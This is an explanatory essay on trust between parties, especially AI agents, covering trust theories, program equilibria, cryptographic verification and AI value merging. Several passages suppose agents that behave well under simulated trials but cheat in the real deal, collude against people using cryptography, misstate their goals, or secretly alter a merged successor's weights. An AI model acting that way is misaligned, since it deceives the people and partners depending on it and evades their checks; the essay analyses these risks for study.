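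The philosopher Richard Holton gives the best-known counterexample to the view that relying on someone's goodwill is enough for trust. A confidence trickster might tell a passer-by that he has lost his wallet. He relies on her goodwill, because his plan will fail if she doesn't care about people in trouble. But he does not trust her, and she does not betray him if she walks on.

Goodwill may not be necessary for trust either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can trust a stranger to behave decently by assuming only that the stranger is committed to common decency. A defendant might likewise trust a judge to apply the law even though the judge plainly dislikes him.

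"Goodwill" is also hard to define. If it means friendly feeling, it excludes many people whom others sensibly trust, but if it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes what Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, called a "meaningless catch all" for any decent motive. Jones was criticising her own 1996 goodwill account as well as Baier's.

### Responding to someone's dependence

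Jones's 1996 account already went beyond goodwill by holding that the trustor also expects the thought "she is counting on me" to move the trustee to act. This explains why people sometimes resent being trusted. Most people wouldn't mind a colleague thinking them kind, but they might well mind the colleague counting on them for a lift every morning. The addition deals less well with tricksters, because a skilled one tells his victim that she is his last hope and relies on that same thought to move her.

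In her later paper, Jones drops goodwill as a separate requirement and asks why people need the idea of trustworthiness when they already have the idea of reliability. Her answer is that people can notice that somebody else's plans depend on them, and treat this as a reason to do what that person expects. Rivers cannot do this, and neither can dogs, although a dog can adjust its behaviour to what it expects another dog to do. On her definition, B is trustworthy towards A in some area if B is competent in it and would take the fact that A is counting on her as "a compelling reason for action". Such a reason is hard to outweigh, but something more pressing can still do so, and trustworthy people who fail you can then explain why.

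Friendship or professional conscience can lead someone to treat your dependence on them as a reason to act, but fear cannot. Frightened people carefully track what you expect only to avoid punishment. Jones tests whether your dependence is one of their reasons by imagining an occasion when the threat is gone and they know it. If they would then ignore your dependence, it was never their reason.

Jones argues that self-interest fails in the same way, and uses one of Hardin's own cases against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that they had an arrangement. Hardin's account predicts this, so the case does not count against it as a guide to when to lend. But the case does show that the officer lacked a partner who would repay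 him without the prospect of future deals. In the two-organisation example, the second agent is like Trifonov if it returns 15 units only to secure future deals.

Jones's account has its own difficulty, because people can count on you without any right to. Suppose a neighbour books a holiday assuming you will look after his dog, though you never agreed to. Declining would not show that you are untrustworthy.

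### Readiness to feel betrayed

Holton distinguished trust from reliance by the trustor's attitude. On his view, to trust people is to rely on them while taking a "participant stance" towards them. The philosopher P. F. Strawson used this phrase for the ordinary attitude of treating people as responsible for what they do, and so of resenting or thanking them. Unlike the trickster, trustors are ready to feel betrayed. Holton's main example is a drama-class exercise in which you shut your eyes and let yourself fall, relying on the others to catch you. He thought you can decide to do this without first believing that they will.

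Critics reply that being ready to feel betrayed does not show that the feeling would be justified. Someone who finds the way home by the light in a neighbour's window might be ready to feel betrayed if the neighbour went to bed early, but the neighbour would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Urban Walker's version comes closer to meeting this objection. According to the Stanford entry, she holds that trustors expect people to act as they should, not merely as one would predict. This excludes the neighbour's case but leaves open why people should act in the ways others trust them to.

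### Commitment without goodwill

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that trust rests on commitment. In her example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and you eat what she leaves. You rely on her, but you have no grounds for complaint if she brings less one day, because she never undertook to feed you. Now suppose that you both enjoy eating together, she tells you what she will bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, she probably owes you an apology.

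On Hawley's account, you trust people with a task when you think they are committed to it and you rely on them to follow through. You distrust them when you think they are committed but you do not rely on them. Commitments can be implicit or trivial, and some come with a job. They differ from commitment devices, which penalize a breach or make it impossible. A bare promise creates a commitment without changing the payoffs.

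One advantage of this account is that it separates distrust from mere lack of trust. In a blog post for the series *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) observes that trust and distrust can both be mistakes, because some conduct is not a matter for either. Someone who trusts a colleague to remind them of a meeting, and is cross when she doesn't, may have mistakenly trusted her in this way.

*Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Jonathan Tallant, 2022) describes two of Hawley's other cases, both about enemies. In one, an honourable person is campaigning to have Hawley imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. He bears her ill will and will certainly not help her, but he is honest throughout, and Hawley sees no need to distrust him. In the other, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert, where the truce that holds in town does not apply. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot, but neither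 has made any commitment. Hawley therefore thinks that each can only guess whether the other will shoot, and that it would be inappropriate for either to trust or distrust the other on this point.

Tallant answers that the desert case shows at most that the strangers *should* not trust each other. One of them may believe that travellers ought not to shoot each other, and may leave his gun in its holster for that reason. Tallant would call this trust. He bases his account on what the trustor believes the other party ought to do, whether or not that party has committed to it.

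Tallant also finds counterexamples to Hawley's definitions. A shopper who buys a Christmas present locally, to support the town's businesses, is not relying on an online retailer's commitment to deliver on time. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, though she may think it dependable. Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner, learns too late that the caterers are well-meaning but incompetent. She has no time to make other arrangements, so she still relies on them, and by Hawley's definition she still trusts them. He proposes replacing actual reliance with a belief about what the other party would do if called upon.

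Andrew Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, objects that Baier, Holton and Hawley all leave no room for being unsure. The two-organisation example supports his objection to Hawley. Suppose the second agent has promised to pay and the first thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will. If the promised return is 15 units, the first agent needs the chance of payment to be above two in three, so it keeps its money. If the promised return is 20, the chance need only be above one in two, so it goes ahead. By Hawley's definitions, the first agent distrusts its partner in the first case and trusts it in the second, though its opinion of the partner is the same in both. Kirton separates trust as an activity, which is reliance, from trust as a state of assurance. In his terms, the first agent is never fully assured, and only its decision to rely changes.

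These objections require changes to the definitions, but they do not refute the idea that people can betray you only by failing to do something they have taken on. However, the first agent cannot use that idea to judge how likely its partner is to pay. If the second agent promises to return 15, keeping all 30 is a betrayal, but this will affect the outcome only if the second agent minds betraying people.

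### Trust that makes people trustworthy

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting to regret it, hoping that the responsibility will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and discussion of it goes back to a 1960 paper by H. J. N. Horsburgh. The trustor acts first and hopes that trustworthiness will follow, which reverses the usual order.

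Philip Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, defines trusting people in the full sense as openly relying on them in the expectation that doing so will give them more reason to prove reliable. That expectation may rest on a belief that they are trustworthy, or that they want others to think well of them. Relying on people openly shows that you have a good opinion of them. They would lose that good opinion by letting you down, so even a vain person could be worth trusting.

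Pettit's mechanism is awkward to use deliberately. If trust means optimism about some motive better than self-interest, as the Stanford entry notes, then people who knowingly play on someone's vanity are not trusting. The trustee may also see through the attempt. Victoria McGeer suggests instead that the trustor's hope shows trustees what they could become and so encourages them to live up to it. Pamela Hieronymi replies that trust extended for its good effects is less than full trust, and that the person who receives it can fairly complain that nobody believes in them. She seems right about the complaint, but such trust may still have the intended effect, as when a teenager resents the parents' doubts but brings the car back undamaged.

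When parties have opposed aims, the size of the first step matters a good deal. Suppose the first agent gains half its stake if repaid, loses all of it if not, and puts the chance of repayment at 50 per cent. Committing 10 units would lose it 2.5 on average, while a trial with 1 unit would lose it 0.25. If the trial raised the chance of repayment in the next 10-unit deal to 70 per cent, that deal would gain 0.5 on average. This is more than the trial's expected loss, so the trial would be worth making.

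A partner who plans to keep the money in the big deal has every reason to pass the trial. This is a danger with any clean record built up while more business is to come. Parents are better placed because they know the child and keep some authority, and because the teenager generally wants more from them than the car. Baier remarked that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters, and a policy of trusting people in order to improve them is especially inviting once others know about it.

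A conflict of values may also weaken the trustee's wish for the truster's good opinion. When the two charities disagree about publishing research a poisoner could use, the one that wants to withhold it may care little for the esteem of people it considers reckless, and its supporters might even admire it for earning the other charity's disapproval. But it may still want the other charity to think it keeps its word. Therapeutic trust is more likely to work when it appeals to this narrower wish, when the stakes start low, and when the trustee will still need a good reputation after the deal ends.

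### Trusting someone with different values

Baier gives the example of an old-fashioned father who leaves the care of his children to their mother. He can sensibly trust her even when he does not understand or approve of everything she does, provided that both want the children to do well. If he learns that she has a radically different idea of what doing well means, and is raising the daughters to overthrow patriarchs and the sons to reject their father's values, he has reason to stop trusting her, even though she may love the children as much as he does.

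Even then, trust can be rational as long as he is confident that her motives for doing what he expects will outweigh the others. Baier says that if he concludes that only fear of him keeps her in line, he is relying on a threat and no longer trusting her. He would then be wise to leave her almost no discretion, since she could use it to change the balance of power between them. Baier does not side with the father, and she proposes that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each side's learning what the other relies on. Relationships that rest on threats tend to fail this test, because people who know that somebody is exploiting their fear look for a way out. Relationships that rest on an open commercial interest would often pass, although Baier would not count relying on that interest alone as trust.

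So goodwill permits trust across a conflict of values, but mainly on matters where the conflict has little effect. Where it has more effect, goodwill can even add to the risk. If the cautious charity wishes its partner well, it might delete the partner's copy of the research for the partner's own good. Jones similarly noted in 1996 that we can expect steady benevolence from people without trusting them, because values we do not share may shape their benevolence.

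Jones's later account requires only that the trustee give weight to the trustor's dependence, not that the two share ends. But a trustee may let a more compelling reason outweigh that dependence, and people with different values disagree about which reasons are more compelling. The cautious charity might break its promise to share data because it believes lives are at stake, and sincerely regard this as an excuse. Jones also notes that being trustworthy towards people from a radically different culture can be hard, since one may not realise what they are counting on.

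Hawley's commitment account fits conflicts of value best. The honourable opponent needs only to be ready to do what he has undertaken to do, without goodwill or a common purpose. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues for a commitment account of political trust, where disagreement about values is normal, and acknowledges that people can contest which norms apply to the commitments. On this account, two charities could trust each other once they had agreed who may publish what, but they would be less well protected if they later disagreed about what the agreement covered.

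### Whether one can trust an artificial agent

On Baier's account, whether the first agent can trust the second, or only rely on it as it relies on its network connection, depends on whether the second can have goodwill. Polite messages are poor evidence that it can. On Holton's account, it depends on whether it makes sense to hold the second agent responsible, and feeling betrayed by a program may be as misplaced as feeling betrayed by an alarm clock.

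When the second agent promises to return 15 units, it presumably commits its organisation, so on Hawley's account the organisation would be the proper object of trust. Hawley doubted this, because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. Matthew Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, argues that an account based on commitments can preserve the distinction. Firms make commitments, and customers resent it when firms break them. If Bennett is right, the first organisation can trust the firm behind the agent and merely rely on the agent to carry out the firm's commitments. But it then has to both trust the firm to give honest instructions and rely on the agent to follow them.

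Other philosophers are willing to speak of trust in the agent itself. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who has written on "e-trust" with Luciano Floridi, defined trust between artificial agents without reference to feelings. One agent assesses another's trustworthiness and on that basis delegates a task without supervising it, which saves effort. Baier would call this reliance, and it is close to Gambetta's account of trust as a subjective probability. But the unsupervised delegation in Taddeo's definition seriously harms the trustor if it goes wrong.

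In a 2012 paper on whether we can trust robots, Mark Coeckelbergh criticised the idea that trust begins with separate individuals deciding whether to extend it, and argued that it is often already present in their social relations. Robots are neither human nor mere tools, and in his view, whether it makes sense to speak of trusting them depends partly on how they appear to us and on their place in those relations. His account explains why people come to treat some machines as partners. It is less useful to the first agent, because a machine can look like a partner and still keep the money.

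Jones's later definition is more practical. It requires the trusted party to respond to being counted on, and one can test for this in an artificial agent by varying the circumstances. One test is whether the agent still does its part when it faces no penalty and has no future business to gain. Another is whether it stops once the other side is no longer counting on it. An agent that passed both tests would at least behave as Jones's trustworthy people do. Sceptics could reply that it does not really take anything as a reason, but this would matter little to an organisation deciding whether to hand over 10 units.

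Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone objected to reducing trust to a single probability. In their account, which is meant for software agents as well as people, the trustor has a goal and believes that the other agent can achieve it and will act, and that relying on that agent is better than doing without it. If the other agent has goals of its own, the trustor also needs beliefs about what that agent intends, why, and how firmly it will stick to its intentions.

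These beliefs matter most when circumstances change. Suppose the second agent has paid up in 45 of 50 deals, and its principal now instructs it to maximise cash by the end of the month. A trustor that relies only on the record still puts the chance of payment at 90 per cent. A trustor that has beliefs about the agent's goals will lower its estimate as soon as it learns of the instruction, whether or not the agent has goodwill in Baier's sense. But the trustor may not learn of it from the agent, which can misstate its goals as easily as it can falsely promise to return 15 units.

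## The view that verification and binding commitments should replace trust

Many computer scientists and some philosophers argue that parties with opposed aims should stop guessing at each other's motives and instead find ways to check or bind each other. If the first agent could read the second agent's instructions, a false account of the second agent's goals would not fool it. If the second organisation had also deposited 20 units that it would forfeit by not paying, the first agent would hardly need to know those goals.

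This approach is most useful when judgements about the other agent's interests and goodwill provide little basis for trust. It could work in a single deal between strangers, in the last deal of a long series, or between two charities that despise each other's values. In Coleman's terms, it would raise the first agent's estimate of the probability of repayment from 60 per cent to near certainty, and the deal would go ahead.

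In a one-off deal, though, the first agent gains little from learning afterwards that its partner kept all 30 units. Before it pays, it needs to know either how its partner will choose or that its partner cannot profit from cheating.

### Agents whose dispositions partly show

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared "straightforward maximisers", who do whatever benefits them most at the moment of choice, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they recognise as a fellow constrained maximiser and defect against everyone else. If everyone's disposition were fully visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

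The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how much visibility this requires. Compared with the 10 units each organisation has if neither sends, mutual cooperation gains each of them 20, exploiting a cooperator gains 30, and falling victim to a cheat loses 10. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, s the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. A constrained maximiser then expects 10 + 20rs − 10(1 − r)e, and a straightforward one expects 10 + 30re. Constraint pays better when

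s/e > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

Constrained members of the population must recognise each other more than twice as often as cheats fool them if they make up half the population, and more than six times as often if they make up only a tenth.

Gauthier concluded that rational people would choose to become constrained maximisers. Critics, including Derek Parfit, objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it once the other side has done its part. People can also fake sincerity. A computer program avoids both problems if the other side can read it and be sure that it is the one that will run.

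### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text as a file. Suppose both organisations in the prisoner's dilemma submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this program, send. Otherwise, keep.*

Each program finds a match and sends its money, so each organisation ends with 30. If one organisation submits anything else, the other's program finds no match and keeps its money, which leaves the one that switched with at most 10. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the program-choosing game. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation stable in a single encounter, even if neither organisation has a reputation to protect. The payoffs are the same as before, but each organisation's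 choice of program now affects what the other's program does.

The scheme breaks easily. In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that a single extra space in one of the texts is enough to break it. Writing "if the programs differ, keep; otherwise, send" also breaks it, even though the program does the same thing. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two organisations that talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those that write their software separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce identical files.

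Running the other program to see what it does is an obvious improvement, but if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will send when facing FairBot. FairBot sends if it finds a proof and keeps otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers in which logicians can also encode statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never sends without a proof that the other program sends too.

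The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual refusal looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot sends, and B the statement that the second one does.
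2. By the way the programs work, the second sends if A is provable, and the first sends if B is provable.
3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so both programs send. In other words, if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. Step 3 uses only the programs' definitions and elementary logic, so the formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need, and both send.

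The argument depends on what the programs do, not how their code is written, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that only searches proofs up to some maximum length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since written out the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

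FairBot also sends to a program that sends to everyone, although it could keep its 10 and finish with 40. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would not send to a partner that always keeps. PrudentBot sends to FairBot and to its own copies, but keeps its 10 when paired with a program that sends to everyone. Openness can therefore harm an agent that always sends, because others can see that it will not retaliate.

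### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the endless loop by adding a small chance of unconditional cooperation. With probability ε, say 5 per cent, the program simply sends. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies what that program does.

When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so a chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain sends without simulating the other. The program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both organisations send. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

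A program that always keeps would receive 40 units from the simulating program in 5 per cent of encounters and 10 in the rest. Its average would be 11.5, far less than the 30 it could have had by cooperating. If the 5 per cent is replaced by a probability ε, the average is 10 + 30ε, so always keeping yields more than cooperating only if ε exceeds two thirds. The simulating program's owner loses half a unit on average against such an opponent, a loss that FairBot avoids.

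Two organisations can cooperate even if they choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the proof-based programs and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, provided that PrudentBot allows for the small chance of unconditional cooperation. The copy-checker does not cooperate with any of them.

| Program | Facing a reworded version of itself | Facing one that always sends | Facing one that always keeps |
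|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| FairBot | sends | sends | keeps |
| PrudentBot | sends | keeps | keeps |
| Simulator, ε = 5% | sends | sends | keeps 95% of the time |

Simulation is harder with three or more parties. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more, and the total can grow without end. A program could instead simulate just one of the others at random, but if it saw that program defect, it could not tell whether that program was the original defector or was punishing one. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines when the simulations stop. They prove that without a shared list, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that copy-checking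 can.

Organisations would rarely show each other everything, but Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs spread through a population. This agrees with Gauthier's inequality, in which cooperation becomes easier as recognition improves.

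### Stable deals can be unfair

Tennenholtz proved that programs can also sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 10 units.

Suppose both organisations submit the same program, under which the second always sends its money and the first sends only 40 per cent of the time. If either submits anything else, the other keeps its money. When both submit this program, the first averages 36 units and the second 12. The second cannot do better by switching, because any other program would leave it with at most 10. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, since neither organisation can gain by sending money to one that always keeps its own.

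Reading each other's programs can therefore assure the parties that a deal will hold, but they still have to agree on which deal to make. This is another form of Dasgupta's problem of many equilibria. An organisation that can publish its program first and refuse to change it has a clear advantage in bargaining, and the other party may reject a lopsided offer out of anger or principle even though accepting would leave it better off.

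### Escrow, attestation and proofs that keep secrets

Escrow is the oldest of the practical tools. Before the first agent commits its 10 units, the second organisation deposits money with a third party, which it forfeits if it does not pay. Like a court's penalty, the deposit must exceed the 15 units the second organisation would gain by cheating. But this ties up more money than the first agent is risking, and somebody has to decide whether a breach has occurred.

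In a smart contract, a program on a blockchain makes that decision. Many computers run the program together and must agree on the result, so no single operator can take the deposit. If the debt is in digital money, the contract can check directly whether the second organisation has paid. If the debt is a set of test results, the contract needs outside information, which it gets through a component called an oracle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

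Another weakness is that an organisation might publish one program and run another. Hardware attestation addresses this using chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program inside. The environment issues a certificate showing which program produced a given output. It can also hide data, so the second organisation could show that it was running the agreed payment program without revealing its customer records.

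A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. You want to convince them that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. They put the balls behind their back, choose whether to swap them, then show them again and ask you whether they swapped. You can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise you have to guess. You would be right half the time, so your chance of getting 20 answers in a row right is less than one in a million. Cryptographers have methods that do the same for computations. For example, a company could prove that its accounts show at least 30 units of cash without disclosing them.

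### What ARIA and CCTI are trying to build

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting nearly £50 million into these tools. The programme's founding document, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes infrastructure that would let AI agents make contracts with each other securely and without intermediaries. ARIA expects to make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents", because it treats secure coordination as a separate problem from making agents capable or faithful to their users.

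One of ARIA's examples is a borrower who shares a financial history with a lender. The borrower now has to take the lender's word that it has deleted the file. ARIA wants agents to agree on what the lender may keep and for how long, and then to obtain cryptographic proof that the lender complied. ARIA says secure hardware is already practical for many such purposes but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, which is still too slow or costly for many uses. It therefore suggests using the hardware where little is at stake.

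The programme funds open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, the Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products. Rival teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027.

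A £2.4 million ARIA grant funds the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its creation on 9 November 2026. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a supplier's agent that tells a manufacturer's agent that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The two firms have never dealt with each other, and the records behind the claims are confidential. Human auditors now check such claims, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It plans to link data to their sources and build proofs from them that keep the data private. It hypothesises that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not. This seems plausible for claims about the supplier's past, but a proof about last year's production is weaker evidence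 of how hard the supplier will work next year.

ARIA acknowledges that the same tools could do harm. Agents that know cryptography might use it to collude against people, and making more of the world checkable could make surveillance easier.

### Three organisations and a dishonest host

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested a shared record in a simulated town. Ten agents, all running on a Grok model, belonged to three organisations and lived there for two simulated days. They had tools for intimidation, assault, theft and arson, which were crimes under the town's rules. Anchor, an agent whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed most of the crimes.

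In ten runs, one organisation hosted the town's platform, blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged complaints. In ten other runs, each organisation used its own software to check a shared record of signed actions. An action took effect only if the other organisations' software accepted it, and an accusation succeeded only if organisations other than the accused's found the crime in the record.

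In half the runs of each kind, a script made one organisation cheat by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from its log and filing accusations against innocent agents.

| Five runs of each | Crimes that took effect | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | none filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | none filed |
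| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints against its agents.

Two of the three authors designed the protocol that the study tested, and all three designed its system of rules, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. A more serious limitation is that the main result follows from the design. The cheating organisation had no say over its own agents' actions, so its script could not have worked, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treated these outcomes as checks on the set-up rather than as hypotheses. Nobody attacked the protocol, no two organisations conspired against the third, and honest software still ran the town. An honest host also did just as well as the shared record. The study shows what the other organisations stand to lose if they rely on a host whose honesty they cannot check.

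The agents' response to the cheating was less predictable. Agents in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though the host upheld none. No agent in those two organisations proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. If agents cannot be relied on to recognise a dishonest referee, the system around them has to limit what the referee can do.

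An earlier experiment in the same work suggests that preventing a breach can be more effective than proving it afterwards. The signed record confirmed 92 per cent of crime reports, compared with 42 per cent when agents had only witnesses. Yet after a penalty, the offender typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Anchor's profile called for conflict, so the penalty probably took away nothing it was seeking. Luck and colleagues foresaw this difficulty with punishing an agent whose goals are unknown.

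### Source code and neural networks

The programs in the theory are only a few lines long, whereas an AI agent's behaviour comes largely from a neural network with billions of numerical weights. The first agent cannot tell from reading those weights whether its partner will return 15 units. Cooper and colleagues accept that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. Attestation can confirm that the agreed network is running, but not how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

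Defenders of verification can reply that simulation doesn't require understanding. The first agent could run a copy of the second through the deal eight times. If the copy had only a two-thirds chance of paying each time, which is the break-even point, it would pay in all eight runs about 4 per cent of the time. Eight payments in eight runs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the deal is worth making.

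This works only if the copy has the same instructions and information as the real agent and cannot tell a trial from a real deal. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that the programs cannot tell, but a capable AI agent might be able to, and could then pay in every trial and keep the money in the real deal. The second organisation may also refuse to hand over a copy, because the first could run it thousands of times to find the worst terms the agent would accept.

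A better reply is to have a short program, rather than the network, control the 30 units. The agents can still negotiate however they like, but the program pays 15 to the first organisation before it releases the rest. Both sides can read the program, and the second agent's motives no longer matter because it never holds the first organisation's share. Many ordinary payments could work this way.

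### Conduct that nobody can specify in advance

The short program can divide 30 units because the parties have agreed on what each should get, but it cannot check whether the second agent did its best to turn the 10 units into 30 or should have warned its partner about a problem. Long contracts are always incomplete, and code can handle the gaps worse than a judge, because it applies the rule as written even when that produces a result neither side wanted.

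Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that their rules could block a forbidden action but could not detect what a permitted message meant to the agents that read it. The agents could still mislead each other or plot against a third party. The two charities would have the same problem. They might verify that neither had published the dangerous research, but they could hardly verify that nobody had hinted at it to a colleague.

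Verification can still be worthwhile when it covers only part of a deal. Suppose that checks and deposits protect 8 of the first agent's 10 units. It now stands to lose 2 units and gain 5, so the probability of honest dealing it needs falls from 67 per cent to about 29 per cent. The agent could then deal with many partners who were not trustworthy enough before. This is a strong reason to check what one can, but partial checking does not replace trust, because the last 2 units still depend on the partner's choice. Partial checking also helps little when most of the possible harm lies in the part that nobody can check, as it may with the charities' research.

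### Trusting the maker of the lock

Verification also depends on whoever builds the chip, supplies the data and writes the rules. An attestation certificate is only as reliable as the chip's design and the manufacturer's protection of the secret keys that sign certificates. A zero-knowledge proof that a factory's emissions are below some limit can be valid even if somebody tampered with the meter. In the simulated town, each organisation checked the record for itself, but all three relied on one protocol, whose designers had not yet published their security audit.

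Sceptics conclude that verification still requires trust, but in someone else. Defenders can agree and reply that the change is often worthwhile. A manufacturer with millions of customers has little to gain from a dispute over 30 units and a lot to lose if customers find that its chips give false readings. The first organisation can judge those interests more easily than its partner's. It can also avoid depending on a single source. If each of three independent data sources has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is under 3 per cent.

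These answers are convincing for a supplier and a manufacturer, but less so when a deal is large enough to make bribing the chip maker worthwhile, or when all three sources copy their figures from the same agency. A flaw in a popular chip could also expose every agreement that relies on it at once. Rival states face the hardest version of the problem, since each may suspect that the other's government has influence over its chip makers. They would have to agree on who should build the hardware, or on how both could inspect it, before they could use it to verify anything.

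## The view that trust needs shared values or shared rules of conduct

A partner's interests protect you only while the partner needs you, and checks cover only the conduct that somebody thought to specify. Some writers conclude that the parties must have something in common that would lead each to do its part even if nobody were watching or paying. They disagree about what the parties must share. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital cash, argues that agents cooperate most easily when they want the same outcomes. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who, according to the AI safety training programme MATS, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives more weight to what he calls procedural values. These are values about how to act, such as honesty, which people can share even when they want quite different outcomes.

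### Merging two sets of values

Agents that care about exactly the same things have no reason to lie to each other or to gain at each other's expense. Few agents start out that way, but Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, thinks AI systems could become so. Dai compares AIs to companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must manage people who have aims of their own. Two AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI and giving it everything they know and own. The third AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which measure how much each AI wants each outcome.

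Suppose one AI cares only about the number of clinics in the world and another only about the number of forests. Each has 10 units of money. Because of where they work, the first can build 1 clinic or plant 3 forests with each unit, while the second can build 3 clinics or plant 1 forest. If each pursues its own goal, they produce 10 clinics and 10 forests. If each worked for the other's goal, they would produce 30 of each, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has to worry that the other will accept its help and give none.

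Now let them build a successor that maximises

wC + (1 − w)F,

where C is the number of clinics, F the number of forests, and w the weight on clinics. If w is one half, the successor spends the first AI's money on 30 forests and the second's on 30 clinics. Each goal does three times as well as before, and neither AI has to hope that the other will keep its side of the bargain, because the successor wants both things.

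Any weight w between 1/4 and 3/4 gives the same result, because the first AI's money goes to forests as long as 3(1 − w) is greater than w, and the second's goes to clinics as long as 3w is greater than 1 − w. But if w rises even slightly above 3/4, the successor builds 40 clinics and plants nothing. The two AIs therefore have to bargain over w. Agreeing on "equal weights" would mean nothing until they agreed on units, because an AI that counted trees instead of forests would have the same preferences but much larger numbers.

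Later events can also leave one side with nothing. If w is one half and a disease kills most saplings, so that a unit of money yields at most half a forest, the successor will build only clinics. The forest-loving AI may still have been right to merge. If it put the chance of such a disease at 10 per cent, it could expect 27 forests from the merger and at most 10 from working alone. Unlike a trading partner, though, it could not walk away when the disease struck, because it had handed over all its assets.

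### What each side must check before it merges

Until the merger is complete, the two AIs have different values, and each could gain by cheating, for example by hiding some of its assets or slipping a different weight into the successor's code. So each has to verify that the successor will maximise the function they agreed on, and that the other has handed over everything it promised. They also have to agree on what the successor will believe, because a successor with the right weights would still neglect forests if it wrongly believed that they grow back by themselves. Dai specifies that merging combines the two AIs' prior beliefs as well as their utility functions.

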